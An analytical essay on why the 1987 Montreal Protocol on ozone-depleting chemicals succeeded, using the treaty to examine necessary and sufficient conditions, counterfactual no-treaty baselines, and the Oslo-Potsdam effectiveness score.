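# What the Success of the Ozone Treaty Can Show About Necessary and Sufficient Conditions

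## The ozone treaty and the explanations offered for its success

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 international treaty. Its parties agreed to cut, and a few years later to end, their production and use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In the 1980s they cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays, cleaned electronic components and formed the bubbles in plastic foam.

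The Montreal Protocol has an unusually good reputation for a treaty. The foreword to a handbook from the United Nations Environment Programme, UNEP (2018), ranks the Protocol and its parent convention among the most successful global environmental agreements in history, and notes that every country in the world has ratified them. UNEP houses the treaty's secretariat and has reason to praise it, but outside scholars mostly agree. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the political scientist DeSombre (2000) wrote that by most accounts the process was "an unqualified success".

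The treaty's success has encouraged people to try to repeat it elsewhere. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, states, "We saved the ozone layer. We can save the climate." Inferring the second sentence from the first requires some knowledge of what made the ozone treaty work, and the literature offers too many explanations. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, by Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, coded earlier studies of the treaty into a database and identified 26 variables that might help explain the fall in production of ozone-depleting substances.

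### From hypothesis to phase-out

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A thinner ozone layer lets more of that light through, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and probably poorer harvests.

1974. The chemists Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, proposed that CFCs were putting the layer at risk. CFCs are so stable that they survive the slow drift up to the stratosphere. There they break apart and release chlorine, which acts as a catalyst: it destroys ozone and comes out of the reaction ready to destroy more. This was a hypothesis built on chemistry. Nobody had yet measured a loss.

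Between 1977 and 1979, several governments acted first on CFCs in spray cans. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that ending the use of CFCs as propellants would remove about 60 percent of the country's CFC emissions. *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), dates the American ban to March 1978. The ban began to take effect that October, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), which also records that Sweden would follow in June 1979 and that Canada had secured voluntary cuts. These steps were cheap because, as Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) points out, a pump-action spray could replace many aerosol cans without any new chemistry. CFC use in refrigeration, foams and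 solvents continued as before.

1985. On 22 March governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate" measures, without saying what those were. Eight weeks later, on 16 May, the British scientist Joseph Farman and two colleagues published measurements of a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* identifies their paper as the first published report of what people came to call the ozone hole. The order is easy to get wrong. The IISD brief lists the aerosol bans of the 1970s among the responses to the hole, which nobody had reported when those bans began.

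1987. More than twenty countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limits each party's "consumption", defined as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by its power to destroy ozone. Consumption of the main CFCs had to stay at or below its 1986 level from mid-1989, and to fall to half that level by the twelve months starting in July 1998. For halons, a related group of chemicals in fire extinguishers, there was only a freeze.

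The treaty also required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years before complying. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits for all parties, including those that voted against, if it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The parties undertook only to "facilitate" financial aid to poorer members, and they set up no fund.

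Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs while the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that results from an Antarctic expedition pointed to man-made chlorine in October 1987, after the treaty was signed. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a NASA-led review by more than a hundred scientists, announced that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic loss. The panel also found that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent between 1969 and 1986.

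1990. Meeting in London, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the decision, which took effect in March 1991. The same meeting adopted a separate amendment, which did need ratification. Its text, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), added more chemicals to the list and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals.

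1992. In Copenhagen the parties brought the end date forward to 1 January 1996, with an exception for uses they agreed to be essential, as UNEP's *Annex I* (1992) sets out. In five years the obligation on rich countries had gone from a half cut over a decade to a near-total ban within four years.

| Agreed at | Ceiling on yearly consumption of the main CFCs in developed countries (1986 level = 100) |
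|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100 from mid-1989; 80 from July 1993; 50 from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 from 1995; 15 from 1997; 0 from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 from 1994; 0 from 1996 |

### Nine proposed success factors

From here on, "success factor" means anything that someone has proposed as a cause of the treaty's success, whether or not anyone has tested the proposal. Nine such factors come up repeatedly.

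- Scientific agreement. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers across several countries, who took the evidence to governments and manufacturers and helped them to form their policies.
- Public alarm. In IISD's account, news of the hole spread fear of skin cancer and eye damage, and political leaders responded to a frightened public.
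- Few producers. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and Europe, made the chemicals, so a few governments could control and watch most of the supply. Epstein and colleagues give this weight.
- Available substitutes. Giving up a chemical costs little if a replacement is at hand, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Dugoua quotes in order to disagree, held that American manufacturers had already begun to switch.
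- Industry's commercial interest. A worldwide limit on CFCs creates a market for whatever replaces them. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how large chemical firms with big research budgets raced to capture it.
- US leadership. American negotiators put forward cuts that looked extreme at first and became the basis of the agreement; Epstein and colleagues take this explanation from the policy scholar Edward Parson.
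- Trade measures against non-parties. A country that stays out loses its trade in the controlled chemicals with the countries inside, which makes staying out less attractive. The economist Scott Barrett argued, in Dugoua's summary, that this solved the problem of enforcement.
- Payments to developing countries. The Multilateral Fund took over costs that had given poorer countries a reason to stay away, and DeSombre regards it as the element that made universal participation possible.
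- Rules that could be tightened without ratification. DeSombre also argues that the voting procedure let governments speed up the phase-out faster than a series of newly ratified agreements would have done.

The trade measures, the payments and the voting procedure on this list are clauses that negotiators wrote, and other negotiators could copy them. The small number of producers was a fact about the chemical industry that diplomats did not arrange. DeSombre relies on this distinction in concluding that the treaty process was remarkable but also lucky, because the ozone problem had features that newer environmental problems are likely to lack.

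The explanations also share evidence. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, broke with the rest of its industry and supported international limits. Haas counts influence over DuPont among the scientists' main achievements. Falkner also sees the decision as a response to growing scientific evidence, but reports that many observers at the time suspected that DuPont was trying to win the market for substitutes. DeSombre explains it through American politics, since US firms expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. All of these explanations may be true, but DuPont's decision is still only one piece of evidence, even though each of the three accounts uses it to support a different factor.

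### Necessary, sufficient, counterfactual

A necessary condition is a factor without which the outcome does not occur. If X is the factor and Y is the outcome, the logical shorthand is "no X, no Y." A candle, for example, needs oxygen to burn. Oxygen alone is not enough, though, because something must also light the candle.

A sufficient condition is a factor, or a set of factors, whose presence guarantees the outcome. Unplugging a radio that has no battery is sufficient to silence it, but not necessary, because switching it off or a power cut would also silence it.

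If a condition is necessary for an outcome, its absence is sufficient to prevent that outcome. Oxygen is necessary for a flame, for example, so a lack of oxygen is enough to prevent one. Claiming that some factor was necessary for a treaty therefore means claiming that no treaty would have come about without it, whatever else had been in place.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. A traveller who reaches the platform as the train pulls out might think, "If I had come ten minutes earlier, I would have caught it." Nobody can repeat the morning to check, but the claim has good support because the train was at the platform ten minutes earlier with its doors open. The claim that catching the train would have meant getting the job has much weaker support, because it depends on an interview that never took place. Counterfactuals about treaties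 also vary in how well they can be supported. Some are about how changing a single clause would have affected the next few months, while others are about how the chemical industry would have developed over half a century without the treaty.

A condition can be necessary in one case without being necessary in general. Suppose a woman is locked out of her house, every window is shut, and no locksmith is available. She needs her neighbour's spare key to get in that evening, but people can get into houses in other ways. Similarly, even if the ozone treaty would have failed without the fund, it would take evidence from other treaties to show that environmental treaties in general fail without funds. Writers on the ozone treaty often begin with a claim about that treaty alone and draw a general lesson from it.

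### What "important" can mean

Most accounts of the treaty do not use the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" strictly. They call a factor important, central or key, which a reader can interpret in at least four ways.

Calling a factor "crucial" can mean that it was necessary. DeSombre comes close to saying so about the ten-year delay for developing countries: the Protocol "would not have been politically possible without this type of differentially timed obligations". DeSombre also reports that the delay failed to persuade most developing countries to join while the promise of money stayed vague. The delay was thus necessary for the agreement itself but insufficient for wide membership. These two statements are consistent only because they concern different outcomes, and a summary that called the delay "crucial to success" would lose that distinction.

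Citing a factor to explain the treaty's success can mean that the factor was sufficient. Hardly anyone writes that one factor guaranteed the result, though the wording sometimes suggests it. DeSombre cites the policy analyst Alan Miller for the view that the prospect of a multi-billion-dollar market gave companies a sufficient incentive to develop substitutes. Taken strictly, that would mean that the prospect of such a market always leads companies to develop substitutes. DeSombre's own account rules out that reading. Many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, and companies had reason to develop them only because regulation would force customers to buy them. "Sufficient" here means enough, given the other conditions already in place.

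That weaker idea is that the factor was part of a sufficient set. A match, dry wood and air together make a fire, but none of them does so alone. Epstein and colleagues make a similar claim about the ozone treaty when they conclude that their variables "all combine" to create the outcome. Such a claim has content only if the set would have failed without the factor. Otherwise the factor was merely present, like the colour of the matchbox. The claim also allows for other sufficient sets. A lighter can replace the match, and another treaty might reach the same result with heavier payments and no trade measures. Someone who holds this view does not need to name a single cause of success, and will distrust accounts that do.

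Finally, it can mean that the factor raised the odds. Epstein and colleagues also say that the Protocol was "not predestined for success" but had several things in its favour that made success more likely. As an invented example, suppose that trade measures raise a treaty's chance of near-universal membership from 40 percent to 70 percent. Among a hundred treaties with such measures, about seventy would reach it, and among a hundred without them, about forty. The measures would be well worth having, but they would be neither necessary, since forty treaties succeeded without them, nor sufficient, since thirty failed with them. Nobody could tell from the result alone whether any one of the seventy successes would have happened without the measures.

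The readings differ in strength, and evidence for a weak one is not enough to support a strong one. A factor that is necessary or sufficient for success will normally also make it more likely, but many factors make success more likely without being either. A treaty that succeeded without trade measures would refute the general claim that they are necessary, but would be only slight evidence against the claim that they help.

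How negotiators should treat trade measures in a new treaty depends on which reading is correct. If trade measures are necessary, a treaty without them will fail, and negotiators should hold out for them even if they must concede almost everything else. If they are sufficient, negotiators can stop worrying about money and science. If they are one part of a sufficient set, they might achieve nothing without the other parts. If they only raise the odds of success, negotiators can reasonably trade them away for something that raises the odds more. The ozone treaty provides only one sequence of events and one result. Which of these claims can it support?

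## Defining the success and estimating the treaty's share of it

People who call the Montreal Protocol a success may mean that governments signed it, that every country eventually joined, that the parties kept tightening the rules, that production of ozone-depleting substances collapsed, or that the ozone layer is recovering. These outcomes are up to eighty years apart, and a factor that helped cause one may not have affected another.

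### Five outcomes

Governments signed the treaty on 16 September 1987, so only what they knew, wanted or expected by then can explain the signing. Over the following decades, more countries joined until all had ratified it, and the parties kept tightening its terms. Parker and Young recount in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* that the parties sped up the schedules for chemicals already on the list and amended the treaty in London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Montreal (1997), Beijing (1999) and Kigali (2016). The Kigali amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs in cooling equipment and do little harm to ozone but warm the climate.

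Production has almost stopped. At a meeting of the parties in November 2026, the treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, said that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's limits do not cover feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Governments left these out because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent of the amount produced would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slower recovery to industrial emissions, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) says feedstocks and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade.

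Recovery is the slowest of the five because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates, which come from the official scientific assessment of 2022. They can be checked against the next edition, whose executive summary is already out and whose full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

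The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Chlorine levels change too slowly to explain the difference. NOAA's scientists attribute the large 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica.

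Some factors came too late to explain some outcomes. The parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, so its payments cannot explain why governments signed in 1987. The expectation of money probably does not explain it either, since the vague promise of aid in the 1987 text did not persuade most developing countries to join. The fund may still have been necessary for universal membership. Votes to tighten the limits also cannot explain the signing, since the parties could hold them only once the treaty existed.

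The outcomes are also linked. If American leadership was necessary for the signing, and the signing was necessary for the fall in production, then American leadership was necessary for the fall in production. Most writers who reason this way argue for the first claim and assume the second. But if companies would have given up CFCs without the treaty, a factor could have been necessary for the treaty without affecting CFC production.

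That makes production the natural outcome for testing the treaty's effect. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, give a general reason to measure emissions, which lie between the rules governments adopt and the state of the environment. Governments can ignore rules they have adopted, and the environment may take decades to respond. For CFCs, production is the nearest thing to emissions that companies and governments recorded.

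### What "no treaty" means

The treaty's share of the fall in production is the difference between what companies made and what they would have made without the treaty (the no-treaty baseline). Production just before the treaty is a poor substitute for this baseline, because production could have changed without the treaty. Helm and Sprinz, who studied European treaties on acid rain, explain that countries might have cut their emissions without any agreement because technology improved, voters cared more, or the economies of Eastern Europe collapsed. A comparison with the pre-treaty level gives the treaty too much credit if production would have fallen anyway, and too little if it would have grown.

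Anyone who says that the treaty worked is making a claim about a world without it. Nobody can observe this baseline, and many researchers dislike relying on it. Helm and Sprinz quote Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, the editors of a 1996 book on thought experiments in world politics, who wrote that "we can avoid counterfactuals only if we eschew all causal inference". They also side with the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1991 that people who cannot run experiments cannot avoid counterfactuals and can only be explicit and careful about them.

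Fearon, Tetlock and Belkin also discuss how to tell a good counterfactual from a bad one. Their tests come down to these:

- The writer states exactly what is different and what is supposed to follow.
- The difference is small, so that most of real history stays in place.
- Everything held fixed is compatible with the difference. It makes no sense to remove a country's navy and keep its overseas empire.
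- The step from the difference to the result rests on regularities that have support elsewhere.

NOAA's report on the 2026 ozone hole contains a counterfactual that does well on all four. The hole covered 27.1 million square kilometres at its largest. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had been as plentiful as at their peak in 2000. Only the amount of these substances changes, the weather stays the same, and the chemistry is well understood. But the estimate doesn't show how much the treaty reduced these substances. The same press release attributes their lower levels to international cooperation, and supporting that claim requires a second counterfactual about what governments and companies would otherwise have done, which ozone measurements cannot provide.

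"Without the Montreal Protocol" can describe at least three different worlds.

In one counterfactual, the talks in Montreal break down in September 1987 and nothing else changes. This is a small change, so it may not have mattered much. Governments had already agreed in Vienna to negotiate a binding treaty, and within six months of a breakdown they would have had the results of the Antarctic expedition and the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel. They might well have signed an agreement in 1988 or 1989, perhaps a stricter one. The treaty's share of the success would then be the effect of avoiding a short delay.

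In another version, governments never reach an international agreement but regulate at home as they see fit. The United States and a few others had already restricted aerosols, and the European Community had promised in 1980 to cap its production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30 percent. This version is harder to defend, because its defenders have to explain why governments that accepted the science and passed their own laws could never agree.

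The most extreme counterfactual assumes that nobody regulates CFCs and their use keeps growing. It removes the aerosol bans of the 1970s and supposes that governments do nothing for decades while the damage mounts. Changing more of the history makes the treaty's contribution look larger, but it also weakens the support for the claim.

### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have simulated the extreme version, which they call the "world avoided". In the best-known study, *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 percent a year. Their model combined chemistry, sunlight and the movement of air, so that ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and the cooling could speed up the loss. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its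 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065.

Later researchers extended the method to plants and climate. Parker and Young describe two simulations, one in which CFC use keeps growing and one in which governments control it as they actually did. In the uncontrolled world, ultraviolet light eventually averages 4.5 times its present level. Ultraviolet damages plants, so by the 2050s they absorb half as much carbon as in the controlled world, and by the end of the century less than 15 percent as much. The unabsorbed carbon adds 0.8 °C of warming. CFCs are themselves greenhouse gases and add another 1.7 °C, so the total warming avoided is 2.5 °C.

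These studies combine a physical claim with a political assumption. The physical claim is that if CFCs build up to a given level, ozone will fall by roughly a given amount, and both laboratory chemistry and the behaviour of the ozone hole support this. The political assumption, which atmospheric models cannot test, is that without the treaty CFC production would have kept growing for most of a century.

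The production record gives the assumption only mixed support. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) used world production figures for the two main CFCs. The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study had gathered these in confidence from producers in eight countries and their foreign subsidiaries. Output reached 812,522 tonnes in 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's paper. It then fell by an average of 3.54 percent a year until the end of 1982, before rising by an average of 6.15 percent a year from 1983 to 1987.

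If the earlier trend had continued, production would have halved in about nineteen years, whereas the later trend would have doubled it in about twelve. A forecaster extending the recent trend would therefore have projected a decline in 1982 and growth in 1987. A good deal of the fall before 1983 came from aerosols, where substitutes were cheap and the reduction could be made only once. The later growth is therefore probably the better guide to demand for refrigeration, foams and solvents, although it covers only five years.

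Small differences in the assumed growth rate have large effects over a long period. Production grows about tenfold between 1987 and 2065 at 3 percent a year, but only slightly more than doubles at 1 percent. A constant rate also leaves out any human reaction to ozone loss. In Newman and colleagues' simulation, a sixth of the world's ozone has disappeared by 2020, and it is hard to believe that no government would have restricted CFCs by then, even without a treaty.

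The simulations are good evidence of the harm the world avoided by giving up CFCs, but they are evidence of what the treaty achieved only to the extent that the world would have kept using CFCs without it.

### Would governments have made the same cuts alone?

Two economists, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, argued the opposite. They treated the ozone layer as a pure public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Countries have a reason to provide some of such a good even without an agreement. Suppose cutting one tonne of CFCs costs a country 4 and brings benefits worth 5 to that country and 10 to the rest of the world. The country will make the cut in its own interest. If a second tonne costs 8 to cut and brings the same benefits, the country won't cut it when acting alone, even though the world as a whole would gain 15. A treaty makes a difference only if it gets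 countries to cut the second tonne.

This theory implies that if each country acts for itself, cuts should rise with national income, because protection from ultraviolet light is worth more to richer countries. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of countries' tastes accounted for most of the variation in cuts in the late 1980s. They suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". The same tests gave a different result for the Helsinki Protocol, a European treaty on sulphur emissions. Murdoch and Sandler's explanation was that sulphur falls more heavily on some countries than on others, so it is not a pure public problem. The difference is at least some evidence that their method does not give the same result for every treaty.

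The journal version, Murdoch and Sandler's *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), became the standard citation for the view that the treaty's first targets required little of anyone. Wagner's 2009 reply, which reused the title, documented that many of the paper's emission figures were imputed, meaning they were estimated because no reported figure existed. The estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. Wagner also concluded that the estimation method had probably created the link between income and cuts.

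A statistician who knows the total cut for a region but not the cut in each country might divide the total among the countries in proportion to their national income. A researcher who then plots cuts against income will find an almost perfect straight line, produced by the statistician's rule rather than by anything the governments did. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, he rejected a positive straight-line relationship.

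Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended their result by arguing that their World Resources Institute figures were the ones available to policymakers at the time, and that a model of policymakers' choices should use the information policymakers had. They also questioned the UNEP data because large producers were likely to stockpile CFCs before converting their factories, and the UNEP figures would include those stockpiles although nobody had yet released them.

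The point about stockpiles is serious, because stockpiles could hide real cuts in the countries that mattered most. The argument about contemporary information is weaker. It may justify using the Institute's figures for what a government believed about other countries. But the outcome to be explained is each country's own cut, and a government did not make a cut that exists only in an estimate.

The main statistical support for the claim that the early cuts were voluntary is unreliable, but Wagner did not show that the treaty caused them either. Even sound data showing larger cuts in richer countries would have fitted both explanations, since richer countries might also accept larger cuts in a cooperative bargain. The dispute also concerns only the first few years. A country might well halve its use of CFCs for its own reasons, starting with the uses that are cheap to replace, and still refuse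 to give up the rest unless others did the same. So even if Murdoch and Sandler were right about the early cuts, their argument would not explain the near-total bans agreed in London and Copenhagen.

### Production before the treaty

A treaty can also affect behaviour before it exists. The Montreal Protocol set its limits as percentages of 1986 levels. Under a 50 percent limit, a country that made 100 units in 1986 could later make only 50, but if it had raised its 1986 output to 120, it could make 60. Producers who expected such limits therefore had a reason to raise their output first.

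Auffhammer and colleagues looked for signs of this. They had separate figures only for the United States, so they modelled everyone else in the data, mainly Western Europe and Japan, as a single player. They estimated how strongly each player responded when the other raised production, after allowing for national income and the price of oil, the source of CFC makers' raw material.

| Period | Extra US output per extra tonne elsewhere | Extra output elsewhere per extra US tonne |
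|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

American producers became less aggressive, while other producers became more so. Auffhammer and colleagues estimated that the net effect was to add about 200,000 tonnes of production over the four years before the treaty, roughly 1 percent of all CFCs ever made. They interpreted this increase as production in anticipation of an agreement.

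Their own estimates give a reason for doubt. Auffhammer and colleagues compare 1983–1987 with the years before 1975 and find that the response outside the United States rose by 0.72. But 0.63 of that rise had already appeared by 1975–1982, when no treaty was in prospect. The obvious cause is the American aerosol ban, which opened a market to foreign producers, as they point out. Only the remaining 0.09 arose during the negotiations, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in a model fitted to thirty yearly observations. So the anticipation effect could be real but much smaller than 200,000 tonnes.

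If the expected treaty did encourage production, some of the growth between 1983 and 1987 would be a result of the treaty. Anyone who extends that growth to estimate a no-treaty baseline would then be crediting the treaty with preventing production that it had encouraged. Even the full estimate of 200,000 tonnes would require only a modest correction, since spread over four years it comes to 50,000 tonnes a year, about 6 percent of output in 1974.

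### A score for the treaty's share

Suppose that someone has settled on a baseline. Researchers in Oslo and Potsdam developed a way of turning it into a number between 0 and 1, which others can then use to compare treaties. The formula in Helm and Sprinz's version of this Oslo-Potsdam score is

score = (actual − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here "actual" is what happened, "baseline" is what would have happened without the treaty, and "optimum" is what a perfect treaty would have achieved. The denominator is the improvement that was possible, and the numerator is the improvement the treaty made. A score of 0 means the treaty changed nothing, and 1 means it did everything a treaty could have done.

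In an invented example, output of a chemical was 100 before the treaty and is 20 now, and the optimum is 0. Output has fallen by 80 percent, but the treaty's score depends on what output would have been without the treaty.

| No-treaty baseline | Output the treaty prevented | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 130: use of the chemical keeps growing | 110 | 0.85 |
| 60: some countries restrict it on their own | 40 | 0.67 |
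| 25: industry abandons it for commercial reasons | 5 | 0.20 |

For the baseline of 130, the calculation is (20 − 130) / (0 − 130), or 110/130. For the same chemical and the same observed fall in output, the treaty appears highly effective in the top row and almost irrelevant in the bottom row.

The score is also more sensitive to errors in the baseline when the baseline is close to the actual result. If the true baseline is 30 rather than 25, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and if it is 20, the score falls to 0. The same five-point error in a baseline of around 130 moves the score by less than 0.01. Critics who think a treaty achieved little are therefore working in the range where the score is least reliable. Helm and Sprinz recommend publishing a sensitivity figure with every score, showing how far the score would move if actual performance changed by one percentage point.

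The formula has a further problem with CFCs that does not arise in the invented example. CFC production is now close to zero, and in most plausible worlds without the treaty it would have approached zero eventually. Once production reaches zero both with and without the treaty, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, even though the world without the treaty might have many more years' worth of CFCs in its stratosphere. Scoring the total produced since 1987 avoids this. Suppose that companies made eight years' worth of CFCs after the treaty, would have made twenty years' worth without it, and could at best have stopped at once. The score is then 12 divided by 20, or 0.60. The best case is still debatable, because stopping at once would have meant doing without refrigeration or medical uses that had no replacement.

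The political scientist Oran Young (not the Paul Young who wrote about the simulations with Parker) criticized the score on grounds like these. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal set out his objections and answered them in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*.

Several objections concern the baseline. In theory, Helm and Sprinz define it as a Nash equilibrium, in which each country does the best it can for itself given what the others are doing. Young objected that there may be several such equilibria and no way to tell which would have come about. He also argued that this definition ignores cooperation outside the treaty, so the baseline is a worst case and the treaty looks better than it was. Another objection is that a model of governments bargaining omits population, economic growth and technology, which affect pollution whatever governments decide.

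Hovi and colleagues conceded that there can be several equilibria but rejected the charge that the baseline must be a worst case. The definition requires only that players do the best they can given what they care about, and people who care about more than money can do that while cooperating. It can therefore accommodate experiments that seem to support Young, in which people put 40 to 60 percent of their money into a common pot in single-round games, even though each would earn most by keeping it. In practice, Helm and Sprinz estimated the baseline by asking experienced policy specialists what emissions would have been, rather than by calculating it from a game, and the specialists could take earlier cooperation into account.

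Hovi and colleagues largely agreed with Young about the omitted causes, but answered that no theory in political science includes everything and that Young had offered nothing better. They added that a wrong baseline often does no harm in comparisons. Suppose a change of rules reduces output from 50 to 20. The score rises from 0.62 to 0.85 with a baseline of 130, and from 0.17 to 0.67 with a baseline of 60. The size of the improvement differs, but the score rises with either baseline.

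Young's remaining objections were that people with different values will define the optimum differently and that the score is too narrow. A treaty can score well on the chemicals it controls while it harms something else or spreads its costs unfairly. For example, a score for the ozone treaty based on ozone-depleting substances would leave out the warming caused by the HFCs that replaced them. Hovi and colleagues accepted that the optimum is open to dispute but defended the single measure as simple enough for others to check.

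Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, replied that the problems with the baseline and the optimum remained, and rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. Young has the stronger argument when the aim is to estimate the ozone treaty's share of the fall in CFCs. The defence that errors cancel out works when comparing the treaty before and after a change of rules, but not when estimating how much of the fall the treaty caused, because that estimate depends directly on the baseline.

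As a partial remedy, Hovi and colleagues suggest using the full range of expert estimates, not just their average. In the invented example, the result would be "between 0.20 and 0.85". Evidence about the choices that companies and governments faced without a treaty would narrow that range, while better production statistics would hardly do so. For example, patent records offer some evidence of whether manufacturers were already developing substitutes.

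## What one success can rule out and what it leaves open

Even if the treaty caused most of the fall in CFC production, anyone who wants to repeat its success needs to know which of its features mattered. The treaty is a single case, and there are logical limits to what one case can show.

One success without a factor refutes the general claim that the factor is necessary, but refuting the claim that it is sufficient requires a failure in which the factor was present.

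| What happened in the one case | Claim it refutes | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome occurred | Such an outcome is impossible | Any claim about its causes |
| The outcome occurred without the factor | The factor is necessary | The factor helps, or would be sufficient |
| The outcome occurred with the factor | The factor always prevents the outcome | The factor is necessary, sufficient, helpful, irrelevant, or a hindrance that other factors outweighed |

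The presence of a factor in one successful treaty is very weak evidence that the factor was necessary. The ozone negotiators met in Canada, for example, but an environmental treaty doesn't need a Canadian host city.

The success of the Montreal Protocol refutes the cynical view that countries never cooperate to protect the global environment. According to PBS's *How The Ozone Hole Can Help Us Communicate Climate Change* (2019), the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon regards the treaty as proof that people can also reverse climate change. But someone can accept that countries sometimes cooperate and still believe that deep cuts in carbon dioxide are impossible, because one success shows only that similar successes are possible, and people disagree about whether the two problems are similar. Jehn (2026) asks why, if the perfect environmental agreement already exists, we do not simply copy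 it, but we would first have to know what to copy.

### What governments lacked in September 1987

What was missing when governments signed the treaty is more informative than what was present.

| Missing in September 1987 | Claim that fails | Outcome for which it may still have been necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole | Governments need such proof before they sign binding limits | The decision in 1990 to end CFC use completely |
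| Replacements for all uses | Governments need a full set of replacements before they sign | The near-end of production |
| A dedicated fund | A treaty needs a fund before governments will sign it and bring it into force | Universal membership |
| Universal membership | Every country must join before a treaty can start or its members can tighten it | The end of production worldwide |

The ozone treaty was signed before the science was certain, so scientific certainty was not necessary for signing. This contradicts the conventional wisdom, described by Pielke (2012) in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, that the science became certain before anything else happened. DeSombre adds that nobody had yet witnessed environmental damage from ozone loss, so visible damage was not necessary either.

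Each refutation applies only to the claim as worded. DeSombre calls it a mistake to think that substitutes were readily available in 1987, while *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that companies had already identified promising alternatives. They can both be right, because companies can identify a promising chemical before they have a product to sell. The 1987 signing refutes the claim that governments need finished replacements before signing a treaty, but it leaves open whether they need promising candidates.

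The absence of China and India also mattered more for some outcomes than for others. The treaty came into force without them in January 1989, and they were still outside it when its members voted for a complete phase-out in 1990. But DeSombre cites an estimate from the time that those two countries alone would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008, so the treaty could hardly have ended world production if they had stayed out and expanded theirs.

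### Rescuing a claim with the word "enough"

Someone who believes that scientific agreement is necessary might reply that the science in 1987, though unproven, was certain enough. Epstein and colleagues summarise the policy scholar Edward Parson as arguing that policy actors considered the scientific assessments "authoritative enough" to influence them. That is a reasonable description of what happened, but it is untestable as a general condition if the only sign of "enough" is that governments acted. The evidence would count as sufficient whenever governments signed and insufficient whenever they refused, so no case could count against the claim.

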